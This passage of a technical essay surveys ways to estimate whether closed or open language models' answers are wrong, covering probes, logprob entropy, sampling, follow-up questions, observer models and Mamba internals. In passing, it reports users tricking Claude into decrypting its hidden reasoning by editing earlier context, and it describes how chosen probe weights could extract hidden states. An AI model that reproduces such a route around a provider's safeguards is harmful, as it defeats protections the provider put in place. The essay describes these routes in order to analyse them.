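The probe has to calculate w·h + b, and the response doesn't contain the hidden state h. A developer can request more data, but OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists no option that returns hidden states. The full list is web search sources and results, code output, screenshots, file search results, input image addresses, logprobs and encrypted reasoning.

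*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that encrypted reasoning is a scrambled copy of the model's raw reasoning. The customer sends it back with the next request and the provider decrypts it, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider storing the conversation. It might be mistaken for a hidden state because it is a long string of unreadable data produced during the model's run. But anyone who broke the encryption would get words, which they could give to an observer model, and not the vectors that the original model computed.

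A developer cannot train a probe through the API because it returns no hidden states. A probe trained on an open model would not work on another model's states, and 20 logprobs are too few to reconstruct even the last hidden state.

### Why an embedding endpoint does not help

Providers also sell *embeddings*. The customer sends a text and gets back a vector, typically from a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Nothing shows that this vector comes from the model that wrote the answer, so the customer can't assume it is the input a probe needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* marks the embeddings endpoint as "Not supported" for the model of that name and gives text as its only form of output, so OpenAI's embeddings must come from a different model.

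An embedding also depends only on the text the customer sends. Suppose a strong model states that the Titanic sank in 1912 because it has stored the fact reliably, and a weak model writes the same sentence as a lucky guess. The two models' hidden states could differ in a way a probe can detect, but the embedding endpoint receives the same sentence in both cases and returns the same vector.

A developer could still collect labelled answers and train a new classifier on their embeddings. This is a legitimate black-box method that uses the embedding model as an observer model. Its accuracy depends on what the embeddings capture about the answer, which may not be much. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, when trained on BERT vectors, did little better than guessing. A current embedding model might do better, but it would still be processing text that another model generated.

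### Copying

Providers are more willing to explain why they hide reasoning text than why they withhold hidden states. The same reasons probably apply to hidden states, but this is an inference.

Anthropic's main worry is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes organised campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, especially its reasoning. The company argues that a copied model can gain those abilities without the original's safeguards against misuse.

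Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning hidden, because a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its own reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. The API now checks that each block of encrypted reasoning comes back with the same context that produced it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models. For some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or accounts linked to it. Anthropic concedes that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and that developers who do it may have to rewrite their software. Presumably it considers the problem serious enough to justify asking that of paying customers.

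OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company showed reasoning from o3 and o4-mini only in summarised form "for safety", but does not explain what the danger is. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide does not explain why logprobs are incompatible with reasoning.

Logprobs and hidden states are riskier to expose than ordinary text if a provider is worried about copying. A copier who sees only the text learns which token the model chose at each position. With logprobs, the copier also learns the probabilities the model assigned to the main alternatives, which gives the new model a more informative target to imitate. Hidden states would add thousands of numbers per token that the new model could learn to reproduce. It is unclear how much faster this would make copying in practice, since text alone already works well enough for Anthropic to worry about it.

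### What the outputs leak about the model

Providers also keep their models' architectures secret, but researchers have already recovered some details from logprobs. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used logprobs from APIs to recover the hidden dimension of production models (the length of their hidden states). They also recovered the final output layer, the unembedding matrix, up to a rotation of its coordinates. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and a similar one that Finlayson and colleagues obtained at the same time. Both results depended on a feature that let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Providers have since removed or restricted that feature, perhaps in response.

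The matrix is part of the model's fixed weights, not the hidden state of any answer. With all the logits at one position, one could in principle have used it to recover the last normalised hidden state there, in rotated coordinates, but not the hidden states of the middle layers. Without control over the logits, even this is impossible.

In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that tighter restrictions still leave something to find. They assumed an API that reveals only the logprob of each token the model actually writes, plus the time it takes to respond. From these they estimated the size of 32 open models, whose true dimensions they could check:

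| Property | Average error | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension | 23% | all 32 |
| Hidden dimension | 9% | those with a mixture-of-experts design |
| Depth and number of parameters | up to about 53% | those with more than 3 billion parameters |

The estimated hidden dimension was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For a model with 2,880-dimensional hidden states, such as gpt-oss-120b, a 23% error is about 660 dimensions. An estimate that rough can still distinguish a small model from a large one, but it isn't precise enough to copy a model's design.

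The method is also expensive. Ellis and colleagues found that it needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. If all of those were output tokens at the $50 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, they would cost more than $10 million. Astra also returns no logprobs, so it could not supply the data. Ellis and colleagues describe a single logprob per token as the minimum consistent with modern APIs, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models now return less than that. Response times would still be available, but interpreting them requires the method's estimate of the hidden dimension, which is based on logprobs.

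These findings explain why a provider might be wary of logprobs, but they don't give a customer anything to run a probe on. A developer could use the hidden dimension to work out how many weights a probe would have, but not to judge whether a particular answer is wrong, because the dimension is the same for every question.

### Data volume

Providers would not want to return hidden states for every token, because hidden states take up far more space than text and each provider has many customers. OpenAI allows its largest standard accounts 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hidden dimension is not public, but a hidden state in the small open model Qwen3-8B takes up 8 KB. At that size, returning the hidden states from one layer would mean sending 328 GB a minute to a single customer using the full allowance.

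Most probes need much less. The same accounts can make 15,000 requests a minute, and returning one hidden state per request would take 123 MB a minute, or about 2 MB a second, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. Volume is a good reason not to return everything, but copying and secrecy better explain why an API returns no hidden states at all.

### Is "inapplicable" the right word?

Papers on uncertainty often dismiss hidden-state methods for closed models in a sentence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), which concerns agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), is typical. It treats logprobs as unavailable on black-box APIs, sampling several answers at every step as too slow and costly, and methods that read hidden states as "similarly precluded by closed APIs". The remaining option is to ask the model how confident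 it is.

Matsnev is right that an outside developer cannot get hidden states from GPT-6 Astra. But one of the five models in the experiments was gpt-oss-120b, whose hidden states were available to anyone willing to download and run the weights. Matsnev's other reason for not training a probe, a lack of labelled examples, may still have applied. The paper's comparison table also lists sampling as "not applicable to black-box APIs", but sampling needs only text, so "not applicable" can only mean "too expensive" here.

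API users cannot run a probe on a closed model because the interface does not expose its hidden states. The provider can read them, so it could train a probe itself, run it on each answer and return the score as an extra field. Google DeepMind already runs misuse probes inside Gemini, so the engineering is feasible at scale. Providers also already return other judgements through their APIs. OpenAI's file search gives each file a relevance score between 0 and 1, and Anthropic attaches a category to some refusals. But the output message that OpenAI documents for its Responses API has no field for an uncertainty score. A company hosting open models could offer such a score without writing much new software, as the example hallucination probes in vLLM Hook show.

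A score from the provider would be most useful for models whose APIs return the least information. Customers of GPT-6 Astra, for example, get neither logprobs nor raw reasoning. The hidden state at the last token of the answer depends on everything before it, including the reasoning, so a probe could use signs of trouble in the reasoning without exposing its text. The provider could also build a score from the logprobs it withholds. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, such a score would have captured much of the benefit, since hidden states added little to token probabilities and sampled answers. But those models answered without long reasoning, so the result might differ for models that reason first.

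### Objections to a score from the provider

The customer cannot check how the provider computed a score. The provider might change the probe without notice, or might prefer not to tell customers how often its product is wrong. If it halved every score to make the model look more reliable, the AUROC would stay the same, but a customer who flags everything above 0.5 would flag nothing.

Customers can still test the scores as a group by labeling a few hundred of their own answers and measuring the AUROC. With 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish a useful score from a random one, but too small to detect a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 after an update.

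A second worry is that scores leak information, but a customer can't reconstruct a hidden state from them if the provider keeps w fixed. Each score gives at most one equation for the thousands of unknown numbers in h, and the next answer has a different h. The provider must not let customers choose the weights, though. With w = (1, 0, 0, …), b = 0 and an unrounded score, a customer could work out the first number in h. Moving the 1 to the second position and resubmitting the same text would give the second number, and for a model as wide as Gemma 4 31B, 5,376 requests would reveal the whole vector.

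Even fixed scores could help a copier, who could train a new model only on the answers with low uncertainty. Returning a coarse label such as "high" or "low" would not prevent this, and it would make the score less useful to everyone else. In the four-answer example used earlier to explain AUROC, if the API reported only whether each score was above 0.5, one pair would be in the right order, one in the wrong order and two tied, and the AUROC would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. The drop is extreme because there are only four answers, but ties reduce accuracy in larger sets too.

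The provider would also have to fit a new probe for every model, and OpenAI's guide alone covers five. GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels of reasoning effort, and a probe trained on answers at "low" may do worse on answers that follow much longer reasoning at "max". This extra work is manageable, because the provider can reuse the same questions and reference answers, have each new model answer them, and include every effort level in the training data. Customers may also have to choose their thresholds again, since a new probe may put its scores on a different scale. If each probe were tied to a fixed version of the model, customers would at least know when to do so.

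Probes often lose much of their accuracy outside the data they were trained on, and a provider can't anticipate every customer's subject. A law firm might get a score that works well on trivia but performs close to chance on contracts. The provider could fit a separate probe on labelled answers from the firm, much as some providers fine-tune models on a customer's data. The firm would need perhaps a few hundred labels and would have to trust the provider with them.

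## Estimating uncertainty when only text or probabilities are returned

Customers of a closed model can still estimate whether an answer is wrong, even though they can't run a probe on the model. If the API returns logprobs, they can compute a score from those alone. If it returns only text, they can send the model more requests or run the answer through an open model.

### Entropy from the top logprobs

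Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, score an answer by how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens while writing it. They call the method black-box, but it needs logprobs and therefore grey-box access. At each token position j, it takes the K largest probabilities and computes their entropy in bits:

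H(j) = −Σₖ p(k, j) log₂ p(k, j)

The *entropy production rate* is the average of H(j) over the answer.

Suppose the three largest probabilities at one position are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The entropy calculated from them is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 = 1.375 bits. At a position with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.005, it is 0.19 bits. An answer with one token of the first kind and three of the second has an entropy rate of 0.49 bits per token. With 39 tokens of the second kind, the rate falls to 0.22, even though the uncertain token may be the name or date that the question asked for.

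A trained version of the method addresses this dilution by taking both the average and the maximum of −p log₂ p over the answer for each rank k, so one uncertain token still counts in a long text. With K = 15 this gives 30 numbers, and a logistic regression trained on labelled answers weights them.

The limit of about 20 logprobs per position has very little effect on uncertainty estimates. If M missing tokens share a total probability of Q, they can add at most Q log₂(M/Q) bits to the entropy. Moslonka and colleagues had Mistral-Small-3.1-24B sample from its 50 most probable tokens. At the median position, the 40 tokens outside the top ten had a total probability below 0.0001, so they could add no more than 0.002 bits. For Falcon3-10B, AUROC stopped improving at about 8 to 10 logprobs.

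The table gives the range of AUROCs across four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten more samples, and HalluDetect is another classifier trained on token probabilities.

| Method | Trained on | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production rate | nothing | 0.746–0.814 | 0.625–0.682 |
| Trained version | TriviaQA | 0.820–0.858 | 0.648–0.732 |
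| HalluDetect | TriviaQA | 0.787–0.861 | 0.628–0.716 |
| SelfCheckGPT | nothing | 0.701–0.811 | 0.593–0.662 |

The trained version lost 11 to 19 points on WebQuestions, which it had not seen in training. Most of the drop is probably because WebQuestions is harder, rather than because of poor transfer, since the untrained score also lost 7 to 16 points. Computing a score takes about 80 microseconds, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

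Moslonka and colleagues did not test closed models or answers with long reasoning. They also found false alarms when a model was uncertain about wording rather than facts, especially at the start of an answer. Confident errors are a more serious problem, because a model that has learned a falsehood well produces probabilities as concentrated as it would for a fact.

### Agreement among sampled answers

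Sampling several answers and comparing them requires only text. Semantic entropy is the best-known score of this kind. Suppose a model answers "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" five times:

- George Eliot
- It was George Eliot.
- George Eliot wrote it.
- Mary Ann Evans
- Jane Austen

A language-inference model groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy H of the groups' shares. If some answers say "George Eliot" and others give her real name, Mary Ann Evans, the score depends on whether the language-inference model groups the two names together.

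| Grouping | Shares | H |
|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 |
| By meaning, without knowing the pen name | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
| By meaning, knowing the pen name | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 |

With grey-box access, one can replace the counts with the probabilities of the sampled texts. If the four texts naming Eliot have a total probability of 0.40 and "Jane Austen" has 0.04, the shares become 0.91 and 0.09, and H is 0.30.

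Counting the answers in each group takes little compute but gives a coarse score. Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways (5, 4+1, 3+2 and so on), so the score can take only seven values and ties are common.

Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than the answer the customer received. In this example, it is 0.50 whether the application shows "George Eliot" or "Jane Austen". SelfCheckGPT distinguishes the two answers because it checks the displayed answer against the samples. Four of the five samples contradict "Jane Austen", and one contradicts "George Eliot".

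If the model names Jane Austen 90% of the time, all five samples will name her with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the estimated entropy will then be zero. With ten samples, the probability falls to 0.35. If the model wrongly names her every time, extra samples won't reveal the error. Logprob methods will miss it too, because the samples are drawn from the distribution that the logprobs describe.

Semantic entropy can also fail on long answers. Li and colleagues found in their OpenHalDet benchmark that it was close to chance on maths problems, with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.52 for two Llama models. The version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language-inference model reached 0.81 and 0.77 on the same samples. A likely reason for semantic entropy's poor result is that two worked solutions rarely imply each other in full, even when they end in the same number, so the method puts nearly every sample in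 its own group. Comparing only the final numbers might fix this.

### Confidence stated by the model

A customer can also ask the model how confident it is. Li and colleagues tested this with one extra request per answer, and the models replied in about three tokens. Four open models had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64, averaged over 17 datasets. On GSM8K maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored exactly 0.500, the score it would get if it stated the same confidence every time.

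P(True), with the probability of "false" as the score, did better than stated confidence in the same benchmark. Its average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72, a gain of 6 to 12 points on each model. Probabilities make finer distinctions than the round numbers people and models tend to write. But the prompts also differed, and the replies were much longer (68 tokens on average), so the probabilities may not explain the whole gain.

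More elaborate requests for confidence may not help. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (2025), Sam, Finzi and Kolter asked Llama 3 models to give three candidate answers with a confidence for each, to give an explanation before the confidence, or to give a confidence at every step of reasoning. All three methods scored between 0.47 and 0.50 on HaluEval.

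### Answers to follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues got much better results by asking many questions and letting a classifier work out what the replies meant:

1. Take the model's most probable answer to a question.
2. Append a yes-or-no follow-up question and record the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Do this separately for about 50 follow-up questions.
3. Add the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer and, if the question has fixed options, the probability of each option.
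4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right.

The researchers wrote nine of the questions, such as "Are you sure about that?", and had GPT-4 write 40 more. Many of GPT-4's questions have nothing to do with the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you have a personality?" They can still be informative, because the probability of "yes" depends on all the text before it, including the answer. Unrelated sentences, such as one about wind in an ancient forest, also gave useful numbers when they replaced the questions, though the questions usually worked better. The method therefore requires only that the replies differ in some regular way between right and wrong answers, even if the model can't assess itself accurately.

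The experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each classifier was trained on up to 5,000 questions, or 1,000 for the 70B and GPT models. The main white-box baseline was a linear probe on the last token's hidden state, from a layer the paper does not specify. A second used the logits for the whole vocabulary. The GPT models' APIs did not provide the hidden states or full logits that these baselines need.

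| AUROC, Llama 3 8B | Probe on hidden state | Follow-up questions | "Do you think your answer is correct?" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.652 | 0.948 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.699 | 0.949 | 0.793 |
| BoolQ | 0.786 | 0.840 | 0.676 |
| HaluEval | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.504 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.891 | 0.833 | 0.549 |
| WinoGrande | 0.593 | 0.533 | 0.516 |
| DHate | 0.978 | 0.858 | 0.661 |

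Across all three Llama models and seven datasets, follow-up questions beat the probe in 12 of 21 cases. Their largest wins were on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where the model writes its own answer, and their largest losses were on DHate, which asks whether a post is hateful. A probe that detects hateful posts may be able to identify which of the model's labels are wrong.

These results show that follow-up questions can beat a particular probe, but not that black-box access is better than white-box access. The probe used a single layer, and the middle layers usually work best. It also had many more weights to fit, because a hidden state in the 70B model has 8,192 numbers, and it had only 1,000 training questions. Asking the follow-up questions also takes about 50 more model runs per answer. A researcher with the weights could read the hidden states during those runs, but Sam and colleagues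 did not test that.

The advantage was much smaller on closed models. On Natural Questions, follow-up questions scored 0.676 for GPT-3.5 and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the best sampling method for each model (0.706 and 0.696). The smaller training set can't explain the fall from about 0.95, because Llama 3 70B reached 0.953 with the same number of questions. The method did better on reasoning tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.732 on maths and 0.792 on programming problems, where no other method exceeded 0.561.

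A classifier trained on one model's follow-up answers can also be applied to another model, because the 50 probabilities have the same meaning for every model. A probe cannot be transferred this way, since hidden states differ in length and coordinates. On SQuAD, a classifier trained on Llama 3 3B scored 0.841 on the 8B model, and one trained on the 8B model scored 0.830 on the 70B. Classifiers also transferred well between datasets. For the 70B model, a classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.793 on SQuAD, while the hidden-state probe was at chance. However, using only the question of whether the answer was correct gave a score of 0.782, so the other questions contributed little in this test.

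The replies change when a provider changes the model. For example, a classifier could tell a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B from a 32-bit one with an AUROC of 0.98. Customers should therefore recheck their own classifier after an update.

### Observer models

A customer can also run an open *observer model* on the closed model's text and fit a probe to the observer's hidden states. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Single Direction of Truth*, using documents followed by a sentence that did or did not agree with the document. Their probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the final full stop.

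The experiments used 1,000 examples from each of two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. An OpenAI model wrote sentences that followed the article and others that added a made-up detail. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote endings for 2,000 short stories in the ContraTales dataset. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years. He goes to the barber for scalp oil in the consistent ending and for a haircut in the contradictory one. The contradiction is logical, so checking for unfamiliar words or names doesn't reveal it.

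O'Neill and colleagues report *F1*, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that are wrong) and recall R (the share of wrong sentences that the probe flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When half the sentences are wrong, flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With Gemma-2 9B as the observer, the probe's F1 was 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.97 on XSum, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on ContraTales, depending on the experiment, which is not far above flagging everything. Gemma-2 27B reached 0.84. Further training the 9B model on 1,000 consistent stories and then refitting the probe raised its score to 0.89.

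The news scores may be inflated because the OpenAI model wrote the true and false sentences under different instructions, and a probe could pick up the resulting differences in style. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their other experiments suggest that the probe also responds to repetition. When they ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest scores were mostly repetitive. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B made its summaries less repetitive and more often false, while subtracting it made them very repetitive. A probe that partly measures copying will do well when true sentences stay close to the article.

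Observer probes can also learn from errors that nobody asked for, as those in *Grounding Probes* did with RAGTruth.

O'Neill and colleagues describe the direction as transferable, and a probe trained on one news dataset did lose little accuracy on the other. But each observer model had its own probe, so the similar results across Gemma-2 sizes show that the method works on several models without showing that a single probe would. The observer never needs access to the model that wrote the text. However, all the test sentences came from OpenAI models, and the experiments do not show whether a probe trained on one writing model's errors can detect another's.

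### Observers and questions answered from memory

The observer has all the text it needs to find a conflict between an answer and a supplied document. If the closed model answers from memory, the observer has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. O'Neill and colleagues did not test this case.

The observer model can detect the closed model's uncertainty only if it affects the wording. For identical text, the observer computes the same vectors whether the closed model's confidence was high or low, as an embedding endpoint would. The observer can still be used to assess whether the text is true.

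That can still produce a good AUROC. Imagine an observer that recognises 60% of the closed model's right answers as true and gives them a score of 0. It recognises only 10% of the wrong answers as false and gives them a score of 1. Everything else gets 0.5. A recognised error outranks every right answer. An unrecognised error outranks the 60% of right answers with a score of 0 and ties with the other 40%. The AUROC is

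0.1 + 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.82

The observer misses nine errors in ten but still does well, because the answers it doesn't recognise are more often wrong. Among those answers, however, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. They probably include answers to the hard questions for which the customer is paying for a stronger model.

Azaria and Mitchell's experiment is direct evidence that observers can judge facts without a document, because the models in it read sentences they had not written. But a strong model's mistakes are likely to be more plausible than the false sentences in that study, which were mostly made by swapping in values from other rows of a table.

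Wilson and Akrout also tested biographies that a language model had written from memory. They used an open embedding model to turn each token into a vector, then fit one matrix to predict each vector from the previous one in accurate texts and another to do so in inaccurate texts. They classify a new text as inaccurate if the second matrix predicts its vectors sufficiently better than the first. They interpret the vectors as observations of the writing model's internal dynamics, but the vectors depend only on the text and the embedding model, so the method has the same limitation as any other that sees only the text. They report that it matches or beats methods that sample answers or look up facts. However, only 32 of the 238 biographies were in the test set, and they chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 and balanced accuracy, which makes those two figures optimistic.

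### Calls per answer

The methods differ more in how many extra requests they need than in how accurate they are. For each method, the table lists the number of extra requests to the closed model per answer and the main kind of error the method misses.

| Method | What the API must return | Extra requests | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production rate | about 10 logprobs per token | 0 | falsehoods written with high probability |
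| Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | text | 5 to 10 full answers | falsehoods repeated in every sample |
| Stated confidence | text | 1 | errors the model stands by when asked |
| P(True) | logprobs | 1 | errors the model stands by when asked |
| Follow-up questions | logprobs | about 50 short replies | errors that leave the replies unchanged |
| Follow-up questions, ten samples each | text | about 500 short replies | errors that leave the replies unchanged |
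| Observer model | text | 0 | errors that conflict with nothing in the document or the observer's knowledge |

Sending many requests can be quick if the replies are short. Sam and colleagues measured 0.89 seconds per answer for all the follow-up questions on a local copy of Llama 3 8B, compared with 2.44 seconds for semantic entropy. With only 5 to 10 questions, the time fell to 0.17 seconds, and the AUROC on SQuAD fell from 0.949 to about 0.90.

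If an API doesn't return logprobs, the customer has to ask each follow-up question several times and count how often the model replies "yes". In a simulation with GPT-3.5's probabilities on HaluEval, using such counts instead of the probabilities lowered AUROC by less than 2 points, but asking 50 questions ten times each takes 500 requests. The method would be far more expensive still with a model that always reasons before it replies "yes" or "no".

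Li and colleagues timed several methods on up to 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity, which uses the logprobs of a single answer, took 4.5 seconds, and stated confidence took 10.9 seconds. P(True) took 174 seconds, presumably because of its longer replies. Most methods that sampled five more answers took between 434 and 444 seconds.

### Comparisons on the same data

The accuracy figures from these studies can't be put in one ranking. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector. Benchmarks differ in whether the errors arose naturally or were written deliberately, in what counts as an error, and in whether the detector has to judge a whole response or find the false words. In one of their examples, the same prediction of which words are false scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and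 the metric. We therefore can't infer much from O'Neill and colleagues' F1 of 0.99 on deliberately written errors about how their probe would compare with an entropy score on TriviaQA.

OpenHalDet avoids this problem by running all its methods on the same answers with the same labels. The table gives the best average AUROC at each level of access.

| Model | Best black-box method | Best grey-box method | Best white-box method |
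|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.625 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.627 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

The best white-box method scored 4 to 7 points higher than the best grey-box method and 6 to 13 points higher than the best black-box method. But internal access alone did not guarantee a good score. On average, white-box methods scored only about one point higher than grey-box methods on Llama-3.1-8B and slightly lower on Llama-3.2-3B.

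The lead of white-box methods also depended on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B's calls to software tools, Azaria and Mitchell's white-box classifier scored 0.932, the best grey-box method 0.832 and the best black-box method 0.788. On multilingual reading questions, the best black-box method slightly outperformed every white-box method.

TruthfulQA is the nearest thing in the benchmark to a test of repeated falsehoods, because its questions invite common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to give it in every sample. TriviaQA has fewer questions of this kind. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

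| Method | Access | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, language-inference version | black-box | 0.920 | 0.666 |
| Stated confidence | black-box | 0.826 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | grey-box | 0.910 | 0.616 |
| P(True) | grey-box | 0.878 | 0.551 |
| Semantic entropy | grey-box | 0.709 | 0.551 |
| EigenScore | white-box | 0.730 | 0.533 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | white-box | 0.917 | 0.769 |

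Comparing samples worked as well as the hidden-state classifier on TriviaQA but fell 10 points behind it on TruthfulQA. EigenScore did even worse on TruthfulQA despite its access to hidden states, because it also measures how much the samples differ. Stated confidence beat the sampling methods here, perhaps because the model can reject a claim on review even if it makes that claim in every sample. But SelfCheckGPT was ahead of stated confidence on the other three models. The test set is also small, with 154 answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT ran from 0.57 to 0.76.

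A customer without internal access might use an observer model to recover some of the classifier's lead on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues found that most of the hidden-state signal on that benchmark comes from whether the answer sounds true by itself, which an observer model can judge from the text. OpenHalDet does not include an observer, so this remains untested.

The benchmark probably also overstates the value of internal access because the best white-box methods were all trained classifiers, while none of the black-box or grey-box methods were trained. There were more white-box methods to choose the best from (eight, compared with five grey-box and four black-box). Sam and colleagues' follow-up questions and Moslonka and colleagues' trained entropy score would be fairer to compare with a probe, because they can learn from the same labelled answers.

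## What a state-space model computes and which signals it exposes

The open models in these comparisons are all transformers. A state-space model carries information between tokens in a fixed-size memory, called its recurrent state, instead of using attention. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presents the best-known design. Models built only from state-space layers can compete with transformers of similar size. *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than Llama 3.1 8B on both versions of a public leaderboard. Hybrid models mix state-space and attention layers.

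### Three tokens by hand

A state-space layer handles many channels separately, each with one input number per token. For one channel it computes

s(t) = A(t)s(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)s(t) + D(t)x(t)

x(t) is the input at token t, s(t) is the recurrent state after that token, and y(t) is the output. A(t) determines how much of the previous state is kept, B(t) how strongly the new input affects the state, and C(t) how the state contributes to the output. D(t) passes the input directly to the output.

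Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C at every token. Mamba computes them from the current input, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others. A(t) depends on the input through a step size. A large step clears the memory and takes in the current token, while a small step preserves the memory. Gu and Dao show that with a one-number state and the simplest settings, the layer reduces to a gate g(t) between 0 and 1, with A(t) = 1 − g(t) and B(t) = g(t).

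Suppose that the memory starts at 0 and D is always 0.5:

| Token | x | A | B | C | State s | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6 | −1 × 1.6 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.12 | 2 × 1.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.74 |

The second token has little effect on the state, and the third overwrites most of it. The first token still contributes 0.36 of the final 1.12, but the state alone doesn't show that. A transformer would keep separate keys and values for all three tokens.

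In a real model, each channel's state has several numbers, and C(t) combines them into one, so the output shows only part of the state. For example, the states (1, 3) and (3, 1) both contribute 4 to the output when C(t) is (1, 1). If the state doesn't change and C is (1, 0) at the next token, they contribute 1 and 3. The state can therefore hold information that doesn't affect the current token's output but does affect later outputs.

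### From the recurrence to the residual stream

The recurrence is one step inside a *Mamba block*, which does the following at each token:

1. It takes the hidden state from the residual stream and normalises it.
2. Two linear projections turn the result into two longer vectors, usually twice the length of the hidden state. One goes to the recurrence and the other becomes a gate.
3. A convolution mixes each number in the first vector with its values at the previous few tokens (three in Falcon Mamba), and a nonlinear function gives x(t).
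4. The recurrence runs separately in every channel and gives y(t).
5. The block multiplies y(t) by the gate, number by number.
6. An output projection returns the result to the length of the hidden state, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

Continuing the example, suppose the gate is 0.5 at the third token, the hidden state there is (0.5, 3), and the output projection multiplies this channel by (1, −2). The gate reduces 2.74 to 1.37, the projection gives (1.37, −2.74), and the new hidden state is (1.87, 0.26). Writing m(l) for everything the block adds,

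h(l) = h(l−1) + m(l)

A transformer layer also adds its output to the residual stream, but in two writes, a(l) + f(l). In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) point out that Mamba and modern transformers both use blocks that normalise their input and add their output to the stream. Some methods for reading a transformer's middle layers need no other architectural feature.

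In vLLM's version of Mamba, each layer returns the block's output, m(l), and the stream as two separate arrays, which the next layer's normalisation step adds together. The array named `hidden_states` contains only m(l), so a hook has to add the two arrays to give a probe the right input.

### Signals by architecture

| Signal | Transformer | Pure Mamba model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | one per layer and token | one per layer and token | one per layer and token |
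| Attention map | one per head | none | one per head, in attention layers only |
| Key-value cache | grows with every token | none | grows with every token, in attention layers only |
| Recurrent state | none | one per layer, updated at every token | one per state-space layer, updated at every token |
| Stored inputs for the convolution | none | last few tokens, in every layer | last few tokens, in state-space layers |
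| Logits | one per vocabulary entry and token | same | same |

Methods that use only text or token probabilities therefore work the same way on all three. The main missing signal is attention maps. The *Mamba* page in Hugging Face's Transformers documentation describes the architecture as completely attention-free.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) treats the residual stream and the recurrent state as two places to observe the same computation. One of the models it studies is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid whose 52 blocks include Mamba-2 (a later version of Mamba), attention and mixture-of-experts blocks. In a mixture-of-experts block, only some of the feed-forward networks run for each token. The hidden state after each block has 2,688 numbers, whatever the block's type. The recurrent states hold only part of the model's memory, because the attention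 blocks also have a key-value cache.

### How large the recurrent state is

Falcon Mamba 7B has 64 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each block doubles the width to 8,192 channels, and each channel has a memory of 16 numbers, so one layer's recurrent state contains

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers

That is 32 times the length of a hidden state. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

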